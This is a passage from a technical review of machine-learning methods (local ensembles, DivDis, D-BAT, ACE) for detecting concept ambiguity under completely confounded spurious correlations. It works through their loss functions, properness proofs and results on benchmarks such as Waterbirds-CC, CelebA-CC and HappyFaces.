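The linear classifier has logit c1·x1 + c2·x2, where x1 is the ground and x2 the animal. Its training loss depends only on c1 + c2, so raising c1 and lowering c2 by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. With the logit as the prediction, the score along this flat direction is |x1 − x2|/√2, which is 0 for a cow on grass and about 1.41 for a cow on sand. If a camera doubles the contrast and gives a cow on grass the values (2, 2) instead of (1, 1), the score is still 0, even though the picture is novel.

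We want an ambiguity detector to behave this way, but the result depends on the kind of novelty. Suppose the classifier also has a weight for a green tint that never occurs in the source data. The training loss does not constrain this weight, so the weight adds another flat direction. A cow on grass with a tint value of 2 then scores 2, higher than the cow on sand.

The method also examines only models close to the trained one. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully replace an ensemble, which can include very different solutions. If a network has not learned to represent the animal, small changes to its weights may not produce the animal rule.

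One test of local ensembles used tables of numerical data, with added columns that were exact combinations of two existing columns. In some test rows, the values in the added columns were drawn independently, so each value was ordinary but the relationship no longer held. Local ensembles detected these rows better than three scores based on the distance to the nearest source example. This case closely resembles a cow on sand, where the cow and the sand are both familiar and only the combination is new.

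A second test used photographs of celebrities, with "male" or "attractive" as the label and glasses or a hat as the shortcut. In the training data, the label and the shortcut always matched. The networks misclassified between 90% and 98% of the test photographs in which the two conflicted, so they relied almost entirely on the shortcut. The table shows each score's AUROC for separating these conflicting photographs from matching ones. One version of the local ensemble uses the gradient of the prediction, and the other uses the gradient of the loss, taking the smaller result over the two possible labels because the true label is unknown.

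| Label and shortcut | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbour, last layer | Local ensemble, loss | Local ensemble, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attractive, glasses | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary novelty scores are unreliable detectors of concept ambiguity. The nearest-neighbour score was close to chance in three of the four cases. The maximum softmax probability gave a moderate signal for "male", but for "attractive" the networks were slightly more confident on the conflicting photographs than on the matching ones. Local ensembles were not much better. One or the other of their two versions had the highest AUROC in three of the four cases. In the fourth, "attractive" with glasses, a nearest-neighbour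 score on raw pixels was slightly higher, but both were close to chance. The better version differed between the two labels, so a user without labelled conflicts would not know which to choose.

### A test that would separate the two properties

To test whether a detector responds to ambiguity or novelty, we need to compare two groups of novel inputs, one on which the candidate concepts agree and one on which they disagree. For the cow and camel classifier, the first group could be cows on grass seen through an unfamiliar camera, and the second could be cows on sand. We then report the AUROC for ranking the second group above the first, which would be 1 for an ideal ambiguity detector. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, it would be about 0.01, because the camera adds 128 to the squared distance and the cow on sand adds only 16.

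The groups should be about equally novel, or a detector could succeed or fail just because one group looks stranger. The experimenter could adjust the strength of the camera's tint until a classifier trained to recognise novel pictures separates both groups from source data equally well. An even better control would also match the kind of novelty. Suppose every source photograph taken at dusk shows its animal from the side, whether cow or camel, while the daytime photographs include front views. A cow on grass seen from the front at dusk is then a new combination of familiar properties, like the cow on sand, but the animal rule and the ground rule both classify it as a cow.

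For methods that train on unlabelled target data, that data should contain equal numbers of both groups. If it contained only cows on sand, the models might learn to disagree on them just because they stand out, as happened with Țifrea and colleagues' new digits.

Madras and colleagues came closest to this comparison, since they knew both candidate concepts and tested inputs on which the two conflict. But they compared these inputs only with photographs that followed the training pattern, not with novel photographs on which the concepts agreed. The AUROC of 0.77 for "male" and glasses might therefore reflect sensitivity to the conflict between the concepts, or to any unfamiliar combination of attributes. The main tests by Li and colleagues, Ming and colleagues and Țifrea and colleagues do not allow the comparison either, because their novel inputs came from outside the known classes.

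## How predictors are trained to disagree

Standard training on the cow and camel photographs tends to produce the ground rule whatever the seed. To get the animal rule as well, we can train two predictors with a loss that depends on how their predictions for unlabelled target photographs compare. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all do this by minimising a sum:

total loss = loss on labelled source data + weight × loss on unlabelled target data.

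The source term makes every predictor fit the labels, and the target term makes the predictors differ. The methods define the target term differently, so they suit different mix rates. All of them need unlabelled examples on which the concepts give different labels.

### DivDis

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, is Lee and colleagues' method. It trains one network with a shared body and several heads, usually two. Each training step works as follows:

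1. Take a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
2. On the source batch, compute each head's cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability it assigns to the correct label.
3. On the target batch, compute the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads.
4. Compute how far each head's share of "cow" and "camel" predictions on the target batch is from an expected share.
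5. Adjust the network to reduce the sum of these terms, with a weight of λ1 on the mutual information and λ2 on the last term.

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. For heads i and j it is

I = Σ P(a, b) · ln[P(a, b) / (P_i(a)·P_j(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels a and b. P(a, b) is the average, over the target batch, of the probability that head i assigns to a times the probability that head j assigns to b. P_i(a) and P_j(b) are each head's average probabilities. If the heads' predictions are statistically independent, I is zero.

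Lee and colleagues don't simply train the heads to give opposite answers, because a head that reverses the ground rule on every target photograph disagrees with it completely but still uses only the ground. Mutual information is as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's.

Step 4 prevents a trivial solution in which a head calls every target photograph a cow and so has zero mutual information with any other head. If half the photographs are expected to be cows, the penalty for this head is ln 2, or about 0.69, before weighting. Lee and colleagues suggest taking the expected share from the source labels when the target is likely to be similar, and they found the results were not very sensitive to this choice.

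On the quadrant problem, the two heads had similar boundaries at first, while they learned to fit the source. After about 100 iterations, the mutual information started to fall and the boundaries moved apart.

### D-BAT

D-BAT stands for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. Pagliardini and colleagues train separate models in sequence. The first model is trained in the standard way and then frozen. The second is trained to fit the source labels too, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. For each such input x, the penalty is

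A(x) = −ln[p1(cow)·p2(camel) + p1(camel)·p2(cow)],

where p1 and p2 are the two models' probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its label independently. If both models are 99% sure of a camel, the penalty is 3.9. If one is 99% sure of a camel and the other 99% sure of a cow, it is 0.02.

The penalty comes from a worst-case argument like the one behind Rosenfeld and Garg's critic. The second model is trained to fit the source while disagreeing as much as possible with the first model on the target.

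The penalty applies to every unlabelled input, including a cow on grass, where the animal rule and the ground rule agree. The larger the penalty's weight α, the more harm this does. Suppose cows on grass are equally common in the source and target batches, the network cannot tell which batch a picture came from, and the first model is certain that these pictures show cows. If p is the second model's probability of "cow", its loss on them is −ln p − α·ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α). The second model would be only 50% sure of a cow on grass with α = 1, but 99.99% sure with α = 0.0001. For a cow on sand, no source label counteracts the penalty, so even a small α favours disagreement.

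Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 0.000001 to 1. They found that larger networks needed smaller values, because a large network can more easily learn to recognise the unlabelled inputs and reverse its answers on them without using a new feature. A smaller α is also better when the unlabelled data resemble the source data.

Training both models at once was also possible, but it was unstable and tended to produce two rather complex rules, neither of which was the simple rule that standard training finds. The aim was to keep that simple rule as a candidate, since nobody knows in advance which features are spurious.

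Daniels and colleagues point out that training in sequence also has a weakness, because the first model may blend the concepts if none is much easier than the others. In the quadrant example, it could learn the diagonal line. Among the lines that fit the training data, the x1 rule and the x2 rule disagree with the diagonal most, so the second model could learn one of them, but neither model would have learned the other.

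Adding a third model is awkward when there are only two labels, because it has to agree with one of the first two wherever they disagree. Its penalty on those inputs is lowest if it assigns 50% to each label, so it would be least certain on exactly the inputs that separate the first two concepts. With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one model predicts and groups all the others as "not this class".

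### ACE

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, applies its disagreement loss only to the target inputs on which the heads are most likely to disagree. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues tested it with two heads and two labels, for which there are two *disagreement groups*: inputs that head 1 should call a camel and head 2 a cow, and inputs for which these labels are reversed. For each target batch, the algorithm does the following:

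1. Multiply head 1's probability of "camel" by head 2's probability of "cow" for every input.
2. Select the k inputs with the highest products, where k is the batch size times the assumed share of this group.
3. Treat "camel" for head 1 and "cow" for head 2 as the correct labels for these inputs, and compute the average cross-entropy.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with the labels reversed, add the source loss, and adjust the network.

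If head 1 assigns 70% to "camel" and head 2 assigns 60% to "cow", the product is 0.42. If this is among the highest products, the input's loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 = 0.87, which falls as both heads become more confident in their different answers. Inputs outside the selected sets have no target loss, so the heads aren't trained to disagree on them. Each head has to predict both labels on the selected inputs, so the loss needs no extra term to stop a head from predicting one label for everything.

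The method amplifies any small initial differences between the heads. It can work even if both heads initially rely on the ground, but the inputs it selects then depend on the heads' confidence. The classifier that relied six times as much on the ground as on the animal gives a cow on sand a 99.3% probability of being a camel. If both heads make this prediction, the product is about 0.007 for the cow on sand and 0.001 for a cow on grass, so the cow on sand correctly ranks higher. But the product is 0.028 for the cow on grass photographed with a low-contrast camera, which the classifier labels with 97.1% confidence. If the target data contain many such pictures, ACE may initially select them instead of the cows on sand.

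### One case under all three losses

Suppose there are 100 target photographs. The animal rule and the ground rule each label 50 as cows and 50 as camels. They differ on ten photographs, five of cows on sand and five of camels on grass. One head applies the animal rule with complete confidence, and the other applies the ground rule.

For DivDis, both heads say "cow" for 45 pictures and "camel" for another 45, and each of the two ways of disagreeing accounts for five. If the heads were independent, each of these four combinations would have 25. The mutual information is therefore

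0.9·ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1·ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

D-BAT's loss is −ln of the probability that the heads disagree. On the 90 pictures where the rules agree, that probability approaches zero as the heads approach certainty, so the loss grows without limit. If both heads stop at 99% confidence, the loss averages 3.53 per picture.

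For ACE with a bound of 0.1 split evenly between the groups, k is five. The highest products belong to the five cows on sand in one group and the five camels on grass in the other. The heads already give these pictures the required labels, so the target loss is zero.

The table compares this pair with three others. In the last three rows, the disagreements are split evenly between the two directions.

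| Pair of fully confident heads | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one rule | 0.693 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Animal rule and ground rule, differing on 10 | 0.368 | Unbounded | 0 | Unbounded |
| Two heads differing on 50 | 0 | Unbounded | 0 | 0 |
| Two heads differing on all 100 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DivDis could reduce its target loss to zero if the heads also disagreed on 40 of the pictures where the two rules agree. D-BAT could reach zero only if the heads disagreed on all 90 of those pictures. At least one head would be wrong each time. The source loss discourages these errors because most of these pictures resemble the source data, but it then conflicts with the target loss.

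### When the true concepts have the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues prove conditions under which this conflict is absent. They call a loss *proper* if no other set of predictions has a lower loss than the true concepts. Their proofs cover the case of two concepts and two labels.

DivDis is proper only if the mix rate equals

r* = P(C1 = 0)·P(C2 = 1) + P(C1 = 1)·P(C2 = 0),

the rate at which the concepts would disagree if they were independent. The actual mix rate is r* minus twice the covariance of the concepts. For two labels, zero covariance means independence, and only independent concepts have zero mutual information. If each concept applies each label half the time, r* is 50%. If both concepts label 80% of the target as cows, it is 32%.

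D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 100%, because its loss reaches zero only when the models disagree on every input. Pagliardini and colleagues' theorem covers this case. It assumes that the first model uses only an object's colour, and that colour and shape conflict on every unlabelled input. The second model must then contradict the first on all of these inputs while still fitting the source data, where colour and shape match. It can do both only by following shape.

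ACE is proper if and only if the assumed share of each disagreement group is no larger than its true share. The true concepts then supply enough disputed inputs to fill every selection. If the assumed share is too large, the selection must include some inputs on which the concepts agree, and ACE penalises the true concepts. The condition applies to each group separately, so a low overall bound can still violate it. In one of Daniels and colleagues' datasets of celebrity photographs, one kind of conflicting photograph made up 49% of the target and the other only 1%. An overall bound of 0.1 is well below the 50% mix rate, but splitting it evenly would require 5% from the rare group, more than the 1% available. For unbalanced data they therefore used a variant that pools the groups and selects the highest products overall.

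A proper loss does not guarantee that training finds the true concepts. As Daniels and colleagues note, standard training is also proper, because it has no target term and the true concepts fit the source perfectly. Two copies of the ground rule fit the source perfectly too. With ACE, any two heads that fit the source and confidently disagree on five pictures in each direction have zero loss, just like the correct pair. A low target loss therefore does not prove that the heads learned the animal rule and the ground rule.

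An improper loss can still lead to the right concepts, because the network cannot make every possible set of predictions. In the quadrant example, D-BAT's loss is improper since the mix rate is 50%. But if the first model is the x1 rule, D-BAT finds the second concept, the x2 rule, because no straight line that fits the source disagrees with the x1 rule more than the x2 rule does.

Pagliardini and colleagues use the quadrant problem to argue that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure". They fix one model as the x2 rule and draw unlabelled points only from the two disputed quadrants. On those points the x1 rule always gives the opposite answer, so its mutual information with the x2 rule is at the maximum of 0.693, while the diagonal line has zero. DivDis minimises mutual information, so it would choose the diagonal. Lee and colleagues' target points fill all four quadrants,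 where the x1 rule has zero mutual information with the x2 rule and the diagonal has 0.131, so DivDis correctly chooses the x1 rule. The objection is therefore correct for a target made up entirely of disputed inputs, but not for Lee and colleagues' problem.

Pagliardini and colleagues also object that mutual information has to be estimated from most or all of the unlabelled data, whereas their penalty is a sum over individual inputs. This problem seems minor with two labels. For 64 confident predictions from independent heads, the estimated mutual information averages about 0.008 nats, when the true value is zero. With 65 classes, as in one of their datasets, there are 4,225 pairs of labels, too many for a small batch to show how common each pair is.

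Small batches matter for ACE too, although its proof assumes that the algorithm selects from the whole target set. Daniels and colleagues used target batches of 64, so a bound of 0.1 gives k = 3 for each group. If the true mix rate is also 10% and the groups are equal, a random batch contains fewer than three inputs from a given group about 37% of the time. In those batches, the heads have to disagree on at least one undisputed input, even though the bound is correct for the whole dataset. A bound somewhat below the true mix rate would make this less common.

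### How ACE narrows the choice

Many pairs of heads can have zero target loss, so ACE depends on other conditions, such as the order in which it selects inputs, to reach meaningful concepts. The bound starts at zero and rises in equal steps after each pass through the data until it reaches its full value. Early in training, the heads have to disagree only on the few inputs with the strongest signs of conflict. By the time ACE selects more inputs, the heads should be better at recognising which ones are disputed. In Daniels and colleagues' tests, this schedule helped a lot when the assumed bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but only slightly with a bound of 0.1.

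ACE also relies on there being few inputs near the boundary between a concept's two labels. Training on definite labels pushes a head's boundary away from the selected inputs and towards such sparse regions. Daniels and colleagues argue that this favours separate concepts over blends. DivDis has no similar pressure towards confidence, because two heads that assign 50% to every target input have zero mutual information and balanced average predictions.

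The test of ACE on the quadrant problem uses a tight cluster of points in the middle of each quadrant instead of evenly spread points. The diagonal line cuts through two of these clusters, while the x1 and x2 boundaries run through the empty space between clusters. Evenly spread points would leave no gap to favour the x1 and x2 rules over the diagonal.

They base their expectation of such gaps on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same categories because these reflect the structure of the world. The expectation is reasonable for cows and camels, since few animals fall between them, but less so for a concept such as "warm", since temperatures vary continuously and people draw the line in different places.

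Daniels and colleagues use the total loss on held-out source and target inputs to choose settings such as the learning rate and the weight on the target loss. When calculating this total, they always give the target loss a weight of 1 and keep the bound fixed, so that they can compare runs trained with different weights. The training weights they chose for ACE ranged from 1 to 8. Calculating this loss requires no target labels, because the heads' predictions determine the groups.

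They argue that source data alone is not enough to make this choice when the spurious correlation is complete. In their tests, ACE's total validation loss tracked its test accuracy almost perfectly, while a lower source loss went with worse test performance. For DivDis, source loss was roughly uncorrelated with test performance. Lee and colleagues had reported that source accuracy was useful for choosing DivDis's settings, but some of the source examples in their bird photographs broke the correlation, which makes source accuracy informative.

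The strong correlation for ACE comes from experiments on datasets with two planted concepts. It might not hold where the heads can easily disagree about something irrelevant.

Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as patent pending. Aligned AI, where Armstrong and Gorman work, partly funded the research, as did a grant from the US National Institute on Aging. Anyone can check the proofs, but the comparison with DivDis and D-BAT comes from people with a commercial interest in ACE, so independent tests would be valuable.

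### From trained heads to a flag

Once the heads are trained, we can run them on each new photograph and measure how far apart their predictions are. Lee and colleagues use the score

s(x) = Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

summed over pairs of heads, where f_i(x) is head i's prediction. If two heads give a cow on sand probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for "cow", they are 0.90 apart. For a cow on grass with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the distance is 0.01. Lee and colleagues rank the inputs by this score and ask for labels for those at the top. To monitor a stream of inputs, we would also need a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the system withholds its answer and asks a person.

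We can use held-out source inputs to measure how often a threshold produces false alarms on familiar inputs, but not on novel ones where the concepts agree. False alarms on these novel inputs can outnumber the correct flags on disputed inputs. Suppose each head misapplies its concept to 5% of target inputs, independently of the other, and we flag every input on which the predicted labels differ. With a mix rate of 10%, 1,000 target inputs produce about 176 flags, of which about 90 are for disputed inputs. With a mix rate of 1%, they produce about 103 flags, of which only about 9 are for disputed inputs. Raising the threshold helps if the heads are less confident when they make mistakes.

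Pagliardini and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by averaging the models' probabilities and computing the entropy of the result, which is highest when the average is 0.50. This score cannot separate concept ambiguity from label ambiguity. Two models that give a picture probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 get the same score as two models that both give 0.50 to a picture blurred past recognition, because both pairs average 0.50. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.90 in the first case and zero in the second, so it is the better score for finding pictures whose labels would settle which concept is intended.

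The uncertainty of a single ordinary model is even less useful. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that using it to choose queries fails when the model has learned a spurious correlation, because the model is then confident about the inputs it gets wrong.

The trained heads can flag individual inputs without further training, whereas the Detectron of Ginsberg and colleagues needs new rival classifiers for each batch. But the heads cover only concepts whose labels differ on some of the unlabelled data used to train the heads. Suppose every cow in the source and target photographs used for training wears an ear tag, and no camel does. Training may not lead the heads to separate "cow" from "tagged animal", so they could agree on an untagged cow. New target data would then require new training.

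### Choosing between the heads

A flag shows that the heads disagree, but not which head to trust. Lee and colleagues offer three ways to find out.

In *active querying*, a person labels the m target inputs with the largest distances between heads, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. Experiments with two heads typically used 16 labels. When only two labels are possible and the heads disagree on an input, exactly one head is right. If the 16 labels split evenly, neither head is likely to match the intended concept. A small majority is weak evidence, since 16 tosses of a fair coin would split 12 to 4 or wider about 8% of the time.

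*Random querying* uses labels for randomly chosen target inputs. It needs more labels than active querying, but a team can collect them before training and also use them to estimate each head's error rate on the target data. Labels from active querying cannot provide this estimate because they cover only the inputs where the heads disagree most.

The third way uses the source data and needs no target labels. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On a source image with a digit next to a vehicle, Lee and colleagues' two heads predicted the same label, but one relied on the region with the digit and the other on the region with the vehicle. A person who knows that the label refers to the vehicle can choose the second head from this one image. If a dataset already has outlines of the relevant objects, a program could compare them with the highlighted regions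 instead.

Comparing the regions each head highlights works well when the concepts occupy different parts of the picture, as an animal and the ground usually do. It would be less informative for colour and shape, because both heads might highlight the same object. A person would then need to see an object whose colour and shape indicate different labels.

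## Results on completely confounded training sets

The most direct test of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE uses a training set in which two known concepts always give the same label. Researchers usually make one by taking an existing dataset and deleting every example in which the two concepts give different labels.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a standard dataset, in 2020 by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto pictures of water or land. The bird and the background do not match in 240 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that relies on the background gets these 240 wrong, so giving them extra weight in training can push it towards using the bird instead. Group DRO and JTT, two well-known remedies for spurious correlations, depend on such examples. Removing the 240 images makes the training set completely confounded, because the background predicts the label correctly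 in all 4,555 that remain. A method that still learns to classify by the bird must have used the target data or its own inductive bias.

Lee and colleagues named the reduced dataset Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation", and made "-CC" versions of two other datasets. The table shows how the main testbeds work.

| Testbed | Labelled source data | Inputs on which the concepts conflict |
|---|---|---|
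| HappyFaces | Smiling faces with the word "HAPPY", unsmiling faces with "SAD" | Smiling faces with "SAD", unsmiling faces with "HAPPY" |
| Waterbirds-CC | Water birds on water, land birds on land | Water birds on land, land birds on water |
| CelebA-CC (hair version) | Blond women, dark-haired men | Dark-haired women, blond men |
| MultiNLI-CC (two-label version) | Contradictions with a negation word, other sentence pairs without one | Contradictions without a negation word, other pairs with one |
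| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | A 0 joined to a top, a 1 joined to trousers | A 0 joined to trousers, a 1 joined to a top |

CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 attributes. These attributes provide many pairs of concepts, so the name "CelebA-CC" covers several tasks. Daniels and colleagues used hair colour and gender, while Lee and colleagues used four other pairs, such as open mouth and lipstick.

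In MultiNLI, a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "nobody", "never" or "nothing". Lee and colleagues kept all three labels, so a rule based on negation alone could identify the contradictions but not separate the other two classes. Daniels and colleagues merged those two into one label, which makes the correlation between negation and the label complete.

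### HappyFaces

Aligned AI released HappyFaces in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. An entrant receives labelled images, in which expression and word always match, and an unlabelled set that contains all four combinations of expression and word. The entrant must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows. The classifiers' performance is measured on a validation set with equal numbers of the four combinations, and Aligned AI kept back a similar test set.

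The benchmark measures success by the lowest mix rate in the unlabelled data at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right, and by the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Both measures reward methods that need few conflicting images. At a mix rate of 0%, the unlabelled images contain no conflicts, so a method could separate the concepts only with prior knowledge of faces or words.

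A score of 0.75 is close to random on this scale. Two copies of a classifier that classifies by the word would score 0.75, because they would label the word correctly on every image and the expression correctly on half of them. Aligned AI's own methods, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the 0–30% range. If the classifiers made no mistakes on matching images, a score of 0.925 means they were right on 85% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% for the two copies.

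One commenter on the post objected that the task looked more like clustering than distribution shift. As a simple solution, he suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters and using the labelled images to find the two that match the source data, A (happy) and B (sad). The remaining two are C and D. One classifier then labels A and C happy, and the other labels A and D happy. He did not expect this to win, since the first step ignores the labels, but he thought a clustering method that used them could do better.

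The objection is a good one because a method could score well on HappyFaces by detecting that two clusters are missing from the labelled data, which is a form of novelty detection. Photos of cows on grass taken with an unfamiliar camera would also form a cluster with no labelled examples, and the same method would treat them as disputed.

The clustering solution also reveals two readings of the labels that the benchmark leaves out. C and D could both be happy if "happy" means that the face or the word is happy, or both be sad if it means that the face and the word are happy. These rules also fit the labelled images perfectly, but an entrant gets no credit for finding them.

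Another commenter asked how to stop entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the face and the other only the word. The answer was to ask them not to, because cropping relies on a person's knowledge of the two features. The first commenter replied that he would want any safety product he bought to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that engineers should know their domain, and said it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring after deployment, where a tool helps those engineers when features that always occurred together in training no longer do. The first commenter accepted this as a good way to frame it. The reply explains what the benchmark is for, but it doesn't show that high scores require more than clustering.

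EffiSciences, a French group, ran a public competition on a similar task, *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023). The images were celebrity faces with the word "old" or "young" written on them. In the 20,000 labelled images the word always matched the face, and in about 70,000 unlabelled ones it matched half the time. Entrants had to classify the age of the face. They could not label images by hand, use other datasets or use models pretrained on anything but ImageNet, but they could submit several solutions and compare the scores. An entrant would learn far more from a leaderboard score based on tens of thousands of hidden labels than from a single labelled image, so the competition tested how well entrants could find candidate concepts more than how well they could choose between them.

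DivDis, trained on a subset of the data, reached only 64%, while a classifier that relied only on the word would get 50%. If the DivDis head was right on all the matching images, it was right on 28% of the conflicting ones, so it still mostly followed the word. On an easier version with hair colour instead of age, DivDis reached 97%. Since the method and the kind of image were the same, the gap suggests that the difficulty of the intended concept matters a great deal. EffiSciences lists four winners (Franck Zibi, then Jérémie Dentan, with Thomas Duboudin and Louis Schweisthal sharing third place) without their scores or methods.

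### DivDis on the "-CC" datasets

Lee and colleagues published their results in 2022 and revised the paper in 2023. They trained DivDis with two heads and used 16 target labels to choose one. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and unintended feature where the model does worst. On Waterbirds-CC, a classifier that relies entirely on the background would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%.

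The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the CelebA tasks, the intended concept comes first and the unintended one second.

| Task | Guessing | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0 | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 50.0 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive, smiling | 50.0 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 50.0 | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
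| Heavy make-up, big lips | 50.0 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3 | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis did much better than the alternatives in most rows. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with Group DRO is uneven, because Group DRO needs examples that break the correlation and does not use unlabelled target data.

The exception is wavy hair, where DivDis did worse than standard training. Standard training had an average accuracy of 87.0% on this task, so the model was probably already using the hair. In that case, training two heads to disagree can lower accuracy without adding a useful concept. Someone who doesn't know which concept the standard model has learned can't tell in advance whether DivDis will help.

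A separate comparison on Waterbirds-CC tested DivDis against other ways of getting two predictors. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. A 2021 method by Teney and colleagues, which makes models differ in how their predictions respond to changes in a pretrained network's features, reached 33.4%. DivDis reached 82.4%.

These numbers support the claim that training for disagreement on target data finds something that training two networks separately does not. The size of the advantage over Teney and colleagues' method is less certain, because Lee and colleagues used their own implementation of it with only two predictors, and the method can benefit from many more. The two comparisons may also have used different training settings. Standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 7.0% in one, while an ensemble of two ordinarily trained networks has 34.8% in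 the other, and averaging two networks that both rely on the background shouldn't make that much difference.

With only 4 labelled target images, DivDis achieved higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the labelled images to the source data and trained in the standard way. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network on the source data and then refitted its last layer on the labelled target images. Both used images selected to help them. The first used only images that break the correlation, and the second used equal numbers from each group.

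DivDis needed fewer labels because it used them only to choose between two trained heads, whereas the other methods had to learn a new rule from theirs. However, it also used a large unlabelled set in which the background did not always match the bird. The result shows that unlabelled images with this mismatch can replace many labels, but it doesn't establish how few labels would be enough when such images are rare.

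The unlabelled data for Waterbirds-CC suited DivDis almost perfectly. According to Daniels and colleagues, the data has a mix rate of about 50%, and the background is about equally likely to be land or water. The two concepts are therefore statistically independent, as the DivDis loss assumes.

### More than two concepts

Two heads are enough for two concepts, but real labels may fit many more. Lee and colleagues tested a case with four, using collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and an object from CIFAR-10. All four pictures predicted the label in the source data but varied independently in the unlabelled data. The researchers measured the accuracy of the best head for each kind of picture.

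| | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Teney and colleagues' method, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

With four heads, DivDis learned the digit almost perfectly and the object hardly at all. The upper bound for objects is only 68.7% because the images were tiny, at 16 by 16 pixels for the whole collage. Doubling the resolution did not help DivDis with the objects, on which its accuracy was 52.7%, while guessing gives 50%. A user who looked for disagreement among these four heads would probably miss most cases in which the object was the concept that mattered.

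The number of heads also matters on the collages. Going from two to four raised accuracy on the house number by almost nine percentage points. The experimenters knew the collages contained four concepts, but a user with an ordinary set of photographs would not know how many there were.

### ACE at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, with mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They used six datasets: Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, two-label MultiNLI-CC, joined digits and clothes, joined digits and vehicles, and the clustered version of the quadrant problem. They trained two heads in each experiment, with ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and repeated each configuration with three random seeds.

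Their main score counts both concepts equally. For Waterbirds-CC, it is the average of how well one head identifies the bird and how well the other identifies the background. They subtract the score of standard training from each method's score to get its gain. ACE appears twice, with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on the mix rate.

| Method | Where it did best | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.1 | At 10%, ahead of all the others | Declined as the mix rate rose |
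| ACE, bound 0.5 | At 50% and above, ahead of all the others | Poor when the mix rate was below 50% |
| DivDis | At 50% | Declined on either side |
| D-BAT | At 100% | Declined as the mix rate fell |

The proofs about which mix rate suits each loss explain these results, except for the decline of ACE with a bound of 0.1. The true concepts still have zero target loss at a high mix rate, because the bound holds. However, the loss then applies to only a tenth of the target inputs, even if most of them are in dispute. Many pairs of heads can satisfy it, and training may find a pair that blends the concepts. A user therefore wants a bound below the true mix rate, but not far below it.

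The averages over six datasets don't show that DivDis's ideal mix rate depends on how common each label is. "DivDis works best at 50%" is a good summary only for balanced data. In CelebA-CC, the ideal rate rises as conflicts become more common, because nearly all the conflicting photographs are of dark-haired women. The ideal is 40% when the actual mix rate is 10%, 75% when the actual rate is 75%, and 96% when the actual rate is 100%. The loss therefore suits CelebA-CC best when three quarters of the target photographs are conflicting.

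D-BAT had a low median score at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets in which neither concept is much simpler than the other, so that the first model learns a blend. That is plausible, but the experimental setup also constrained D-BAT. Because D-BAT trains its models in sequence, each model got half the batch size and half the total training time. The researchers also chose the weight on its disagreement loss with a validation measure that they consider less suitable for D-BAT than for ACE. The gap might be smaller in an independent comparison with better-tuned settings.

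ACE's results also depended on whether it set a separate minimum for each kind of conflict or pooled the two kinds. Separate minimums did substantially better on the three balanced datasets, and pooling did substantially better on the three unbalanced ones. The main results use the better version for each dataset. Someone with unlabelled photographs would have to guess which kind of conflict is more common, or run both versions to find out.

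### Recovering the mix rate

To test whether validation loss can be used to find the right bound, Daniels and colleagues ran ACE on their four image datasets with many combinations of the total bound and the bound for the rarer kind of conflict. They then smoothed the losses and chose the highest bound at which the loss was still in the bottom 20% of its range.

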